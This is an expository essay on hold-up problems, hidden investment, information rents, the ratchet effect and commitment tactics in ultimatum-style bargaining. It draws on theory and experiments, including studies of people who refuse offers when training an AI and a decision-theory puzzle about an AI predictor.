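Gul (2001), in *Unobservable investment and the hold-up problem*, showed that the result is very different when the seller can quickly make another offer after a refusal. After a refusal, the seller thinks the buyer probably didn't invest, so he lowers the price to avoid losing the sale. A buyer who did invest can foresee this and wait, so the seller can't get a price near 2 even at the start. This requires some chance that she hasn't invested, because a seller who was certain she had would hold out for 2.

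As the time between offers shrinks toward zero, investment approaches the efficient level. The buyer recovers her cost and the seller takes the whole net gain. In the example, nearly every buyer would invest, and the seller would earn close to 1.5 instead of 1. He earns more because he cannot observe her investment and cannot commit to a final offer. If he could predict whether she had invested, he would charge her 2 when she had, so she would not invest and he would again earn 1.

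Akçay, Meirowitz and Ramsay (*Two-sided Unobservable Investment, Bargaining, and Efficiency*, 2016) extend the analysis to hidden investments by both sides. They find that investment and trade are efficient in equilibrium if the bargaining rules are the best available given what each side expects the other to have invested.

Hidden investment can also work with a single offer if the cost of investment rises steeply enough. In Krähmer's version, the buyer chooses the probability *f* that the good will be worth 2 to her. Suppose this costs *f*/2 + *f*²/2, so each increase in the probability costs more than the last. If the seller charges 1, she chooses *f* = 1/2, which is efficient. Charging 2 would earn him no more, because he would sell only half as often. She nets 1/8, and he earns 1, the same as if she had not invested. The higher cost helps her because it keeps her from investing so much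 that he would raise the price.

### Hold-up in the laboratory

Standard theory predicts that an investor who faces a selfish, fully informed proposer will not invest. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) tested this prediction with students in Stockholm in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*. A seller could invest 60 kronor (about 8 dollars at the time) to create 100 kronor. The buyer then proposed how to split the 100 in an ultimatum game, so a seller who refused the offer lost her 60. Each pair played once, anonymously.

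In one version the players could not communicate. In another the seller sent a written message with her investment, and in a third the buyer sent one before she decided.

| Version | Pairs | Sellers who invested | Average offer | Investor's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 40 | 35% | 48.6 | −12.9 |
| Seller writes | 33 | 64% | 63.3 | −6.4 |
| Buyer writes | 30 | 53% | 70.0 | +8.8 |

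Even without messages, about a third of the sellers invested. The most common offer was 80, which covers the seller's cost of 60 and splits the remaining 40 equally. Offers above half are very rare in ordinary ultimatum games, so some buyers evidently took the seller's cost into account. Others offered very little, and sellers who invested lost money on average.

Sellers' messages raised the investment rate significantly, while the increase with buyers' messages could be due to chance. But only buyers' messages made investment profitable on average. When buyers sent the messages, ten of the 16 investments followed an explicit promise of 70 or 80, and the buyers kept all ten promises. When sellers sent them, nine of the 21 who invested threatened to refuse anything below the split they suggested. Five buyers offered less anyway, and only one seller carried out her threat, while another who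 had demanded 80 accepted 30.

Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference with inequality aversion and a dislike of breaking one's word. A buyer who feels bad about being ahead finds it easier to keep a promise of a fair split. A seller who dislikes inequality finds it harder to carry out a threat, because refusing leaves her with a loss of 60 while the buyer loses nothing.

Their model also shows that a responder's dislike of being behind does little to protect her investment. The responder from the ultimatum game whose α is one half refuses offers below 25. If she is a seller who has invested 60, her threshold is still 25, but she would invest only if she expected an offer of at least 70. A selfish buyer who knows her threshold offers 25, so she does not invest. Sellers will invest only if enough buyers are willing to share by choice. Ellingsen and Johannesson calculate that this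 requires at most a quarter of buyers to be entirely selfish, while the usual estimate is 30%. The model therefore predicts no investment without messages, and they suspect that some sellers invested by mistake or for fun.

Messages also helped when the bargaining was more symmetric. In a later experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson, *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (2004), both players named their demands after the investment. Without communication, investment was low and the demands often failed to match. Investors did at least as well when the buyer sent the message as when the investors sent it themselves.

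Hiding the investment had a weaker effect than the theory suggests. *Does making specific investments unobservable boost investment incentives?* (Sloof, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans, 2007) compared investments that the other player could see with ones he could not. Secrecy increased investment when investing was expensive and fairness gave people little reason to do it, but made no difference when fairness gave them more reason. A partner can't reward generosity he doesn't see, so an investor who hides her investment may gain an information rent but lose a reward.

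In *Price-setting power vs. private information*, Sloof (2008) instead hid the responder's reservation value and left the investment visible. The 160 participants played several versions. In one, the seller invested *I* at a cost of *I*², which made her good worth 4,000 + 100*I* to the buyer. She then received an outside offer, equally likely to be 0 or 4,000, and the buyer made a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

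If the buyer can see the outside offer, he matches it, so a selfish seller invests nothing. If he can't, he chooses between offering 0 and 4,000. Offering 0 loses the sale half the time, which costs him 50*I* on average in lost profit. Offering 4,000 overpays by that amount half the time, which costs him 2,000 on average. He therefore offers 4,000 once *I* reaches 40. The seller's best choice is to invest 40, below the efficient level of 50, because this costs her 1,600 and raises her expected payment by 2,000.

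Private information should have raised her investment from 0 to 40, but Sloof found that it had no effect. People did invest more when they could set the price. He found the results roughly consistent with inequality aversion, and Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2017) also conclude from earlier experiments that social preferences strongly influence this kind of investment. If investors already expect a fair share, hiding their reservation value adds less incentive to invest. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about investment when the proposer is known to care only about his own payoff, because the investor could not count on fairness.

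## Hiding the threshold or misleading the party that estimates it

A responder earns an information rent by passing for someone who would refuse a low offer. Suppose each worker produces 100 coins for an employer. Some workers have a poor alternative, worth 20, and others have a good one, worth 70. Each accepts any wage that at least matches her alternative, and the employer can't tell them apart. If he offers 70, everyone accepts, and the workers with the poor alternative gain 50 each. If he offers 20, he keeps 80 on each worker who accepts but loses the workers with the good alternative.

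Offering 70 earns the employer 30 per worker, but if more than three eighths of the workers have the poor alternative, he earns more by offering 20. He then offers 20 and no worker gets a rent, even though he still can't tell the workers apart. So hiding a poor alternative helps a worker only if enough people who look like her really would turn down a low wage.

### Choosing an uncertain value

Sometimes the responder can choose how much uncertainty the proposer faces. For example, a student chooses a degree, and employers see the degree but not how productive it has made her. In *Information Design in the Hold-up Problem*, Condorelli and Szentes (2020) study a buyer whose value for a good lies between 0 and 1, and who chooses the probability distribution it is drawn from. The seller sees the distribution but not the value, and then names a price.

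In the simplest version, the buyer can choose any probability distribution for the good's value to her at no cost. If she made the value 1 for certain, the seller would charge 1 and leave her nothing. She does better if the value is at least *x* with probability *p*/*x*, for every *x* from some floor *p* up to 1. The seller then sells with probability *p*/*x* at a price of *x*, so he earns *p* on average at every price in that range. He has no reason to charge more than *p*, and at that price she always buys. If she worries that he will choose a higher price anyway, she can shift a little probability from the top value to the floor, which makes him strictly prefer *p*.

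After paying *p* she keeps −*p* ln *p* on average, which equals Tekdir's limit for a market where the seller earns *p*. A lower floor lowers the price but also makes high values rarer. She keeps 0.23 with a floor of 0.1 and 0.35 with a floor of 0.5. Her best floor is 1/*e*, about 0.37, where she and the seller each get 0.37.

Her rent comes with a smaller total surplus. If her value were certain to be 1, the surplus would be 1, but the two sides now share only 0.74.

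The buyer can keep much more if very high values are possible. *Buyer-Optimal Demand and Monopoly Pricing* (Condorelli and Szentes, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, caps the good's average value to her but lets her spread the possible values widely. If the average is 1 and the highest possible value is 10, the paper's formula gives a price of about 0.20, so she keeps 0.80 on average. If the highest possible value is 100, the price falls to about 0.13. The seller knows she might value the good very highly, but he would lose too many sales if he charged a high price.

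This strategy works only if the seller can see which probabilities the buyer chose. If he can't, she would always choose higher values. Expecting this, he charges 1, so she gets nothing. The strategy also fails if several buyers compete for the good and the seller must set a single price, because that price is 1 in every equilibrium.

The first of these problems is less severe in Krähmer's model of hidden investment, where the investor keeps something if each further increase in value costs more than the last. Krähmer also finds that hold-up can disappear if these costs rise steeply enough and risky investments cost no more than safe ones. He suggests that hold-up may therefore be worse in mature markets than in young ones, because in mature markets small, predictable improvements cost less than risky ones.

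### Learning less about one's own value

A buyer can choose how much to learn about a good's value to her before the seller names a price, even if she can't change that value. *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017) works out how much she should learn. In the paper's example, her value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she will pay up to her best estimate of it.

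If the buyer learns nothing about her value, she estimates it at 0.5, and the seller charges 0.5. If she learns her exact value, he also charges 0.5 but sells only half the time. If she learns only whether her value is above 0.618, her estimate is either 0.309 or 0.809. He can charge 0.309 and always sell, or charge 0.809 and sell 38% of the time, and he earns 0.309 on average either way. At the lower price she gains 0.191 on average, which is more than she gains from knowing her exact value.

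The buyer does best when her information produces estimates between about 0.20 and 0.87, distributed so that the seller again earns the same from any price in that range.

| What the buyer learns | Price | Seller earns | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Whether the value is above 0.618 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| The best information for her | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Her exact value | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

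With the information that is best for her, the buyer always buys, including the one time in five when the good is worth less to her than the price. Her information never changes her decision, so she gains only from the lower price. Roesler and Szentes prove that no other way of learning leaves the seller with a smaller profit.

The seller has no reason to lower his price unless he knows what kind of information the buyer has. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) examines a buyer who pays for information in private. As the cost of information shrinks toward zero, the outcome approaches the worst equilibrium possible when learning is free. A buyer who can secretly learn more therefore can't count on the price of 0.20.

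### Refusing in order to teach

When the two sides deal more than once, the proposer can learn from earlier answers. A worker who accepts a low wage this year shows that she would probably accept it next year, so she has a reason to refuse it now.

Suppose the employer makes an offer in each of two years, half the workers have the poor alternative, and everyone values a coin next year as much as a coin now. If workers accept any wage that matches their alternative, he offers 20 in the first year and learns which workers have the poor alternative. In the second year he offers 20 to those who accepted and 70 to those who refused. He earns an average of 95 per worker over the two years, and no worker does better than their alternative.

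Workers who expect the employer to learn from their answers won't all accept a low offer. Suppose he offers 50 in the first year. If every worker with the poor alternative accepted, he would take a refusal as proof of the good alternative and offer 70 the next year. A worker with the poor alternative would then gain 30 by accepting and 50 by refusing, so she would refuse. The same holds for any first-year wage below 70. Some of these workers might still accept, but too few to make a low offer worthwhile, and it would earn him at most 56.

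His best plan is to offer 70 in the first year, which everyone accepts. He learns nothing from this, so he offers 20 in the second year.

| Case | First offer | Second offer | Employer earns per worker | Worker with poor alternative gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers don't look ahead | 20 | 20 or 70 | 95 | 0 |
| Workers look ahead | 70 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Employer commits to 20 in both years | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 |

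The employer would earn more if he could make a binding promise to ignore what he learns. If he committed to offering 20 in both years, a worker with the poor alternative would gain nothing by refusing. Without that commitment, his ability to learn costs him 10 per worker.

Her gain also depends on how patient she is. If she values a coin next year at only half a coin now, a first-year wage of 45 is enough to make her accept, and she keeps 25 instead of 50.

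Economists call this the ratchet effect. The name comes from planned economies, where a factory that beat its target got a higher target the next year, so managers held output down. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole analyzed the problem in 1985 for a planner who cannot commit to future terms. Oliver Hart and Tirole showed in 1988 that the effect can be strong in a long relationship. In their model, a seller rents out a good period by period, and if both sides are patient enough, until close to the end he charges a price low enough for a low-value buyer to accept.

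Even a buyer who wants only one deal can gain by refusing an offer if the seller will make another. Under the Coase conjecture, as *Durable Goods Monopoly with Free Disposal* (2025) describes it, a seller who can't commit to his future offers loses nearly all his bargaining power if both sides are patient and can negotiate indefinitely. He sells almost immediately, at a price close to the lowest value any buyer might place on the good. Gul's result on hidden investment relies on similar reasoning.

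### Pricing algorithms and patient buyers

An online seller may be able to make the promise that the employer could not, by announcing a pricing algorithm and sticking to it. Kareem Amin, Afshin Rostamizadeh and Umar Syed studied this in 2013 for a seller who meets the same buyer many times, as in auctions for online advertising space. They measured how much revenue the seller loses because the buyer answers strategically instead of honestly. They proved that if the buyer cares about later rounds as much as the current one, every algorithm loses revenue in proportion to the number of rounds.

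For example, suppose a buyer returns 100 times and her value for the good is either always 1 or always 2. To earn nearly 100 from a buyer with a value of 1, the seller's algorithm has to sell to her in nearly every round, at an average price of no more than 1. A buyer with a value of 2 can copy her answers and gain nearly 100. The seller therefore can't earn much more than 100 from the buyer with a value of 2, although he could have earned 200 if she had answered honestly. He could earn more from her only by selling less often to the buyer with a value of 1.

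The seller can do much better against a buyer who is less patient than he is. Suppose a buyer with a value of 2 faces a price of 1.50, and the seller's algorithm will lower it to 1 only after she has refused a certain number of times in a row. She gains 0.50 a round by accepting now, or 1 a round after the price falls. If a coin in the next round is worth 0.9 coins to her now, requiring seven refusals is enough to make her accept at once. If it is worth 0.99, the algorithm must require 69. The seller loses a sale each time a buyer who really won't pay 1.50 refuses, so he loses more sales when he has to require more refusals to test patient buyers.

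Amin and colleagues designed algorithms whose average loss per round shrinks toward zero when the buyer discounts the future. Mehryar Mohri and Andrés Muñoz Medina improved on them in 2014. In 2017, Alexey Drutsa reduced the total loss further, so that it grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is hardly at all. These results assume the buyer's value stays the same and the seller keeps to his announced rule. If he later uses what he has learned to raise the price, patient buyers again have a reason to refuse.

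### People who think they are training an AI

People refuse more offers when they believe a machine is learning from them, though perhaps not for strategic reasons. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. Participants who were told that their answers would train an AI to make offers rejected more unfair offers, whether or not they would benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a summary from Washington University in St. Louis.

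*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments of this kind. In the first, 213 participants each answered 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. Each participant's bonus was 5% of what she earned in one randomly chosen round, so refusing an offer of $3 or less cost her at most 15 cents.

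Those who thought they were training the AI refused offers of $1 to $3 more often than the others did (p = 0.01). The two groups did not differ significantly on offers of $4 to $6. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person also made no significant difference.

These participants may have been investing in better offers for themselves, as the workers in the two-year example do. The second experiment tested this by adding a group who trained an AI that only other people would meet. Both training groups refused more low offers than the control group (p < 0.001), with no significant difference between the two. They also refused somewhat more of the offers from $4 up, mostly those of exactly $4. So self-interest can't be the whole explanation, although participants may have hoped others would train a fair AI for them in return.

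Other results also suggest that people were not thinking strategically. In the 2024 paper, participants who had trained an AI kept refusing more offers in a later session, even though the researchers told them that their answers would no longer train it. A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), had participants train an AI that would respond to offers in a later session. Some of them would be making those offers themselves, so they could have earned more in both sessions by accepting low offers and teaching the AI to do the same, but they still refused low offers.

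A proposer can get misleading data even if nobody intends to mislead him. If he estimates thresholds from people who refuse more because they know he is learning, his estimates will be too high for people who don't, and he will offer them more than he needs to. But the stakes in Treiman and colleagues' experiment were small, and they never told participants how the AI would use their answers. They suggest people might refuse even more if they knew the AI was trying to maximize its own earnings.

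### Where concealment fails

All these ways of teaching the proposer work only if he learns mainly from the responder's answers. If he can predict from other data what she would accept, she gains nothing by refusing. For example, an employer who knows that a worker has the poor alternative will treat her first-year refusal as a bluff and offer 20 again.

Even an imperfect forecast can change the employer's offer. Suppose only a quarter of workers have the poor alternative, so that the employer would offer everyone 70 in a single year. If his forecast of each worker's type is right 60% of the time, only a third of the workers he classes as having the poor alternative really do. That is below three eighths, so he still offers them 70. Once the forecast is right more than about 64% of the time, he offers them 20. At 90% accuracy, a worker with the poor alternative gains 50 only when the forecast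 is wrong, or 5 on average.

He can also build such a forecast from other people's choices. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) reports that a neural network trained on people's choices in simple two-player games predicted such choices better than the leading theories of strategic behavior. Those games were not bargaining games, so the result is only indirect evidence about thresholds. The paper also finds that people's ability to choose the best response depends on the game's complexity, which is a problem for anyone who has to plan a bluff over many rounds.

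A buyer's uncertainty about what a good is worth to her doesn't protect her from a seller who can predict her estimate of its value. She will pay up to that estimate, so the seller charges exactly that and takes the whole surplus, even if neither of them knows the good's true value to her.

Other responders can also reveal her threshold. A quarter of the same workers have the poor alternative. If those with the good one can show a written offer from another employer, the employer could pay 71 to anyone with proof and 20 to everyone else. His earnings would rise from 30 to almost 42 per worker. Workers with the good alternative would gain 1 by showing their offers, while those with the poor one would lose 50 even though they had revealed nothing.

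When workers' alternatives vary widely in value, this can happen in stages. Workers with the best alternatives show proof of them, so the employer lowers its estimate of the silent workers' alternatives and offers those workers less. The next-best group then has a reason to show proof, and so on. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately described this process in 1981 for sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. The process requires proof because a worker without another offer can still claim to have one.

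Silence still protects a worker if enough workers with the good alternative can't prove they have it. Suppose that out of 100 workers, 25 have the poor alternative and 75 the good one. If 30 of the 75 have their other offer in writing, 70 workers stay silent, and 25 of them, or 36%, have the poor alternative. That is just below three eighths, so the employer offers the silent workers 70. If 45 have it in writing, 25 of the 55 silent workers, or 45%, have the poor alternative, and the employer offers the silent workers 20. The 30 workers who have the good alternative but can't prove it then turn him down.

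## Committing to reject low offers before they are made

A responder can't hide her threshold from a proposer who can forecast it from other data, but she can still change it. Suppose a worker produces 100 coins for an employer and would accept a wage of 10. If, before he makes his offer, she binds herself to refuse anything below 50, an employer who forecasts accurately will predict a threshold of 50, and he does better to pay that than to go without her. His forecast then leads him to offer her half the surplus, when he would otherwise have kept most of it. This assumes she is actually bound, which is often hard to arrange.

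### The power to bind oneself

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) makes the classic argument for this tactic. It starts with two parties who know each other's limits and would both prefer any price between those limits to no deal. Whatever price they consider, at least one of them would have settled for something worse, and the other knows it. Nothing in the situation determines where they stop, unless one of them becomes unable to give way.

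In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows what it is worth to her, so he won't believe that she would walk away from a price of $17,000. She therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs her $5,000 if she pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost her $22,000, so she would walk away. Once she shows the seller the bet, he must sell for $16,000 or not at all.

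The seller can try to undo the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threatening to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling suggests that the buyer could bet with many people, so that reaching them all would cost the seller too much.

People can also bind themselves by giving up authority. A board that can't meet again for months may instruct its buying agent to pay no more than $16,000. Union leaders who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2. The leaders then can't accept $1.60 even if they want to, and management knows it. This reduces the leaders' control over their members, but they can expect a better offer.

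Schelling later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The 1956 essay became the second chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

### How the first-mover advantage changes hands

In the ordinary ultimatum game with 100 coins, the proposer keeps 99 because a selfish responder's threat to refuse a low offer isn't credible.

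Now suppose that the responder can bind herself to a minimum before the offer, and that the proposer sees it and can't bind himself. Backward induction again starts with the last move, but she no longer has a choice there because her minimum determines whether she accepts. If the minimum is 99, the proposer keeps 1 coin by offering 99 and gets nothing by offering less, so he offers 99. She can work this out in advance, so she names 99, or perhaps 100 if she trusts him to agree when he has nothing to gain. Their payoffs are then the reverse of what they would be without her commitment, even though he still makes the only offer.

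The most she can claim depends on the proposer's reservation value. The seller's machine, for example, is worth 100 to a buyer and 60 to a dealer. If the buyer has no alternative, she can commit to a price of 99 and get 39 of the surplus of 40. If he can buy an equally good machine elsewhere for 85, he gains 15 without her and won't pay her more than 85. The surplus from their deal is then 25, and she can get 24 of it by committing to 84.

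This kind of commitment can also protect an investment. The responder in the hold-up model invested nothing because she expected the proposer to take the whole return. If she can commit to rejecting any offer of less than nearly all of it, she invests close to the efficient amount. But if the proposer must also invest beforehand, he now has to worry that she will take his return.

Committing to reject low offers helps the responder only if the proposer can't make a commitment too. Schelling imagines a society where members of a cult treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A member who says them wins against anyone outside the cult. Between two members, the first to make a firm offer wins, and if they bargain by letter, their commitments may cross in the mail and leave them with no deal.

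### A better predictor that gets less

Schelling's buyer has to show the seller her bet, but she may not need to if the seller can predict what she will do. Vladimir Slepnev described a small game in 2011 in which one player can predict the other. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses it as a puzzle about how an ideal AI agent should make decisions.

A human and an AI agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. For example, if they write 4 and 3, they receive $4 and $3.

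The AI can simulate the human completely, so it knows what she will write. She can't simulate the AI, but she has heard that it predicts very well. She reasons that if she decides on 9, it will foresee this and write 1, since a larger number would earn it nothing. She writes 9, the AI writes 1, and she gets $9. She shouldn't write 10, because the AI would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

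Writing 9 would be a gamble against a player who couldn't predict her. If that player expected an even split and wrote 5, she would get $5 by writing 5 and nothing by writing 9.

The AI, which is the better predictor, gets $1, and the human gets $9. Soares and Fallenstein call this result "uncomfortable." It seems that knowing more should never hurt, because a player can always ignore the extra knowledge. They compare the human's inability to predict the AI to a first-mover advantage. She can't adjust her number to the AI's, so the AI has to adjust to hers.

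Once she has decided on 9, the AI's forecasting skill helps it, because an opponent who failed to foresee the 9 would probably write more than 1 and get nothing. But the AI is worse off because she knows about this skill. If she didn't, she might not risk writing 9. Ignoring its forecast would help the AI only if she expected it to do so. If she knew that it would write 5 whatever she did, she would write 5 too. The employer in the two-year wage example had the same problem, since he would have earned more if he could have promised to ignore what he learned.

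Commenters in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum discussion of the game, disagree about whether the human has made a commitment. One objects that she has only made a move, and that she is a predictor too, since she correctly expects the AI to write 1. Another replies that her predictability works like a binding commitment, because the AI can rule out that she will write anything lower than her chosen number. That seems right for this game. A third commenter points out that the result would be the same if she showed her number and left the room before the other player chose. But she does have to go through with it, because if she would lose her nerve and write 5, a perfect predictor would foresee that and write 5 too.

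### The paradox of omniscience

The political scientist Steven Brams had found the same effect in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or keep going. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) gives the usual payoffs, ranked for each driver from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Her payoff comes first in each pair.

| | He swerves | He keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
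| She keeps going | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If he is omniscient and she knows it, she keeps going. He foresees this and swerves, because he prefers the payoff of 2 from swerving to the 1 from crashing. He can't escape by declining to play, since that amounts to swerving. Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* points out that an omniscient player can still die in a crash.

Brams (2007) calls this the paradox of omniscience in *Superior Beings*, a book on game theory and theology first published in 1983. It affects only some games. In the chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, he considers the 78 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In Chicken and five others, the ordinary player can get her best outcome at the omniscient player's expense, but she is guaranteed it only if he is omniscient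 and she knows it. In two more games, she can hold him to an outcome that is worse for him than for her, although both would prefer another one.

The ultimatum game is closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma, because a selfish proposer who foresees a firm demand does better by meeting it, as long as it leaves him something. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, so a player who foresees betrayal has no reason to cooperate.

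Brams proposes resolving the paradox by letting the players respond to each other with further moves after their initial choices. In Chicken, both players swerving can then be a stable outcome if they look far enough ahead. Jordan (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Game theory and omniscience* that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. Even if Brams is right, his solution wouldn't help a proposer who makes a single final offer, because he has no later move with which to answer a firm responder.

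### What the commitment depends on

Suppose the worker would accept 10 but commits to rejecting any offer below 50. She gains only if she commits early enough, the employer foresees her commitment, he is able and willing to change his offer, and meeting her demand leaves him better off than an impasse.

A commitment to reject low offers has to come before the final offer, because it can't change the offer afterward. If the employer has already made a final offer of 10, a worker who binds herself to refuse it only loses the 10. Schelling describes police officers who carry numbered tickets that they can't erase. An officer who writes down a car's license number before speaking to the driver can no longer give in to a threat, so the driver has no reason to make one.

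A predictor may make his forecast long before his offer. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that would cost him and an AI agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay, so an agent that he expects to refuse loses nothing. Suppose he bases his forecast on a copy of the agent's code taken before the agent could bind itself to refuse. The later commitment can't change the copy, but it still protects the agent if the blackmailer can work out from the copy that the agent would make it. Similarly, a worker who commits after the employer has made his forecast gains only if the employer took that commitment into account.

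If the employer doesn't foresee the commitment, he offers 10 and she has to refuse. She loses 10, and he loses 90. Schelling therefore calls a commitment a needless loss of flexibility unless the other side can clearly see and understand it. A predictor may learn of the commitment without being told, but this depends on his data. If his forecast relies on her age, her job and how similar people have behaved, he could easily miss a commitment she made yesterday.

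Even if the employer foresees the refusal, he may not be able to raise his offer. A firm that has to pay everyone in a job the same wage won't raise it for one worker. Or he may choose not to raise it. Paying her 50 would leave him with 50 instead of nothing, but if ten other workers who now accept 10 would hear of it and make the same commitment, giving in would cost him another 400, so he would rather lose her. Schelling notes that a party with many other negotiations can use them as a reason to stand firm, provided the others would learn of the concession. A secret deal might therefore still get her the 50.

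The proposer may also care about more than money. If he dislikes getting less than she does and his α is one half, he prefers no deal to keeping less than 25 coins, so she can't get more than 75 by committing. A commenter in the forum discussion makes a similar point about playing against God, who might value punishing a greedy opponent more than the dollar that opponent leaves him.

A demand fails if meeting it would leave the proposer worse off than no deal, even if he foresees the demand perfectly. The seller who commits to a price of 84 loses the sale if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere for 80. Schelling warns that a negotiator can take a fixed position beyond what the other side can concede.

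She therefore needs to know something about the proposer's limit. Suppose she knows only that the most the buyer will pay is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. Her best commitment is to a price of 80, which he accepts half the time. Of the average surplus of 20, she gains 10, the buyer keeps 5 as an information rent, and 5 is lost when he refuses. If she could see his limit as clearly as he can see her commitment, she would gain nearly all 20.

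### When the forecast is unreliable

A real forecast is sometimes wrong, so the worker has to weigh a better offer against the risk of an impasse. If she doesn't commit, she gets 10. If she commits to 50, the employer foresees it with probability *q* and offers 50. Otherwise he offers 10, which she has to refuse. She gets 50*q* on average, so committing raises her expected payoff only if *q* is above 0.2.

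| Case | Worker expects | Employer expects | Lost through impasse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Commitment, *q* = 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Commitment, *q* = 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Commitment, *q* = 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Commitment, *q* = 0.8 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Commitment, *q* = 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

She can gain from making a commitment even when it wastes much of the surplus. If *q* is 0.5, then on average she gains 15, the employer loses 65, and half the surplus is lost.

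In general, *q* has to be larger than the amount she would get without committing divided by the amount she demands. In the forum discussion's version of the number game with numbers from 0 to 3, a player can safely write 1 and get $1, or write 2 and get $2 if the other player foresees it. Writing 2 is therefore better only if the forecast is right more than half the time. In the original game, a human who could count on $5 by writing 5 would need a *q* above 5/9 to risk writing 9.

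By this rule, the larger the demand, the less reliable the forecast has to be. A commitment to 90 is worthwhile once *q* is above about 0.11. This assumes that *q* stays the same as the demand grows. But an employer may be less likely to foresee a commitment that few people would make, and a demand of 90 leaves little room for error about his alternatives.

A generally accurate forecast can still leave *q* at zero if commitments are rare. Suppose one worker in 100 has committed to 50, the rest would accept 10, and the employer forecasts each worker's type with 95% accuracy. Out of 10,000 workers, he correctly classes 95 as committed and wrongly classes another 495 that way, so only 16% of the workers in that class have really committed. If he offers each of them 10, he earns about 75 per worker, compared with 50 if he offers them 50. He therefore offers everyone 10, and the committed workers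 get nothing.

If one worker in ten has committed, 68% of those he classes as committed really are. Offering them 10 would earn him only about 29 per worker on average, so he offers them 50, and *q* rises to 0.95. With a forecast this accurate, he raises his offer to this group once about 4% of all workers have committed. A worker who is nearly alone in committing would need to show him proof, as Schelling's buyer does with her bet.

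The result also depends on how much the employer fears an impasse. If he cares only about his average earnings, he offers a worker 50 once he thinks there is more than a 44% chance that she has committed. Soares and Fallenstein assume their blackmailer is very risk-averse, so even a modest chance of refusal deters him. An employer who could not easily replace a worker might likewise offer her 50 even when he thought it fairly unlikely that she had committed.

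## What makes a refusal credible

A worker can announce that she will refuse any wage below 50, but the announcement does not change what she will want when the offer comes. If the employer offers 10, she can take it or have nothing, so she is better off taking it. An employer who can forecast her choice ignores the bluff.

The worker can get 50 from an employer who predicts well only if she would actually turn down 10. That can happen if someone else makes the choice for her, if she cares about something besides the money, or if she uses a method of deciding that accounts for more than the offer in front of her.

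### When pretending to be stubborn works

In a long negotiation, a party may be able to make her refusal credible just by pretending to be stubborn, if the other side can't tell that she is pretending. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model two parties who divide a surplus, each with a small chance of being stubborn. A stubborn party always demands the same share and never takes less, and a flexible party can imitate a stubborn one. If the two demands add up to more than the surplus, each side waits for the other to give in, even though both would rather have their money sooner.

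Suppose both sides demand 60 out of 100 coins, each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, and a week's delay costs each of them about 10% of what they end up with. Levin's lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006) show how to solve this model. A flexible party can give in now and get 40 coins. Waiting another week costs her about 4 coins but gains her 20 if the other side gives in first, so she is willing to wait only if the chance of that is at least 20%. In equilibrium, flexible parties give in just often enough to keep the other side willing to wait, at a rate of about 20% a week.

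The longer a party holds out, the more likely she is to be really stubborn. The probability rises from 1% at the start to 7% after ten weeks, 55% after twenty and 100% after 23, when every flexible party has given in. A flexible party expects the equivalent of 40 coins, no more than if she had given in at once, so the delay wastes about a fifth of the surplus.

Patience matters a great deal in this contest. If a week's delay reduces the value of a deal by 5% for one side but still by 10% for the other, the less patient side has a 90% chance of giving in immediately. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero. In that limit, if stubborn parties can have many different demands, the two sides divide the surplus in inverse proportion to their impatience, so the more patient side here would get two thirds.

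*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) tested the model in the laboratory by adding stubborn bargainers to the game. The results broadly agreed with the theory, and participants imitated the stubborn bargainers.

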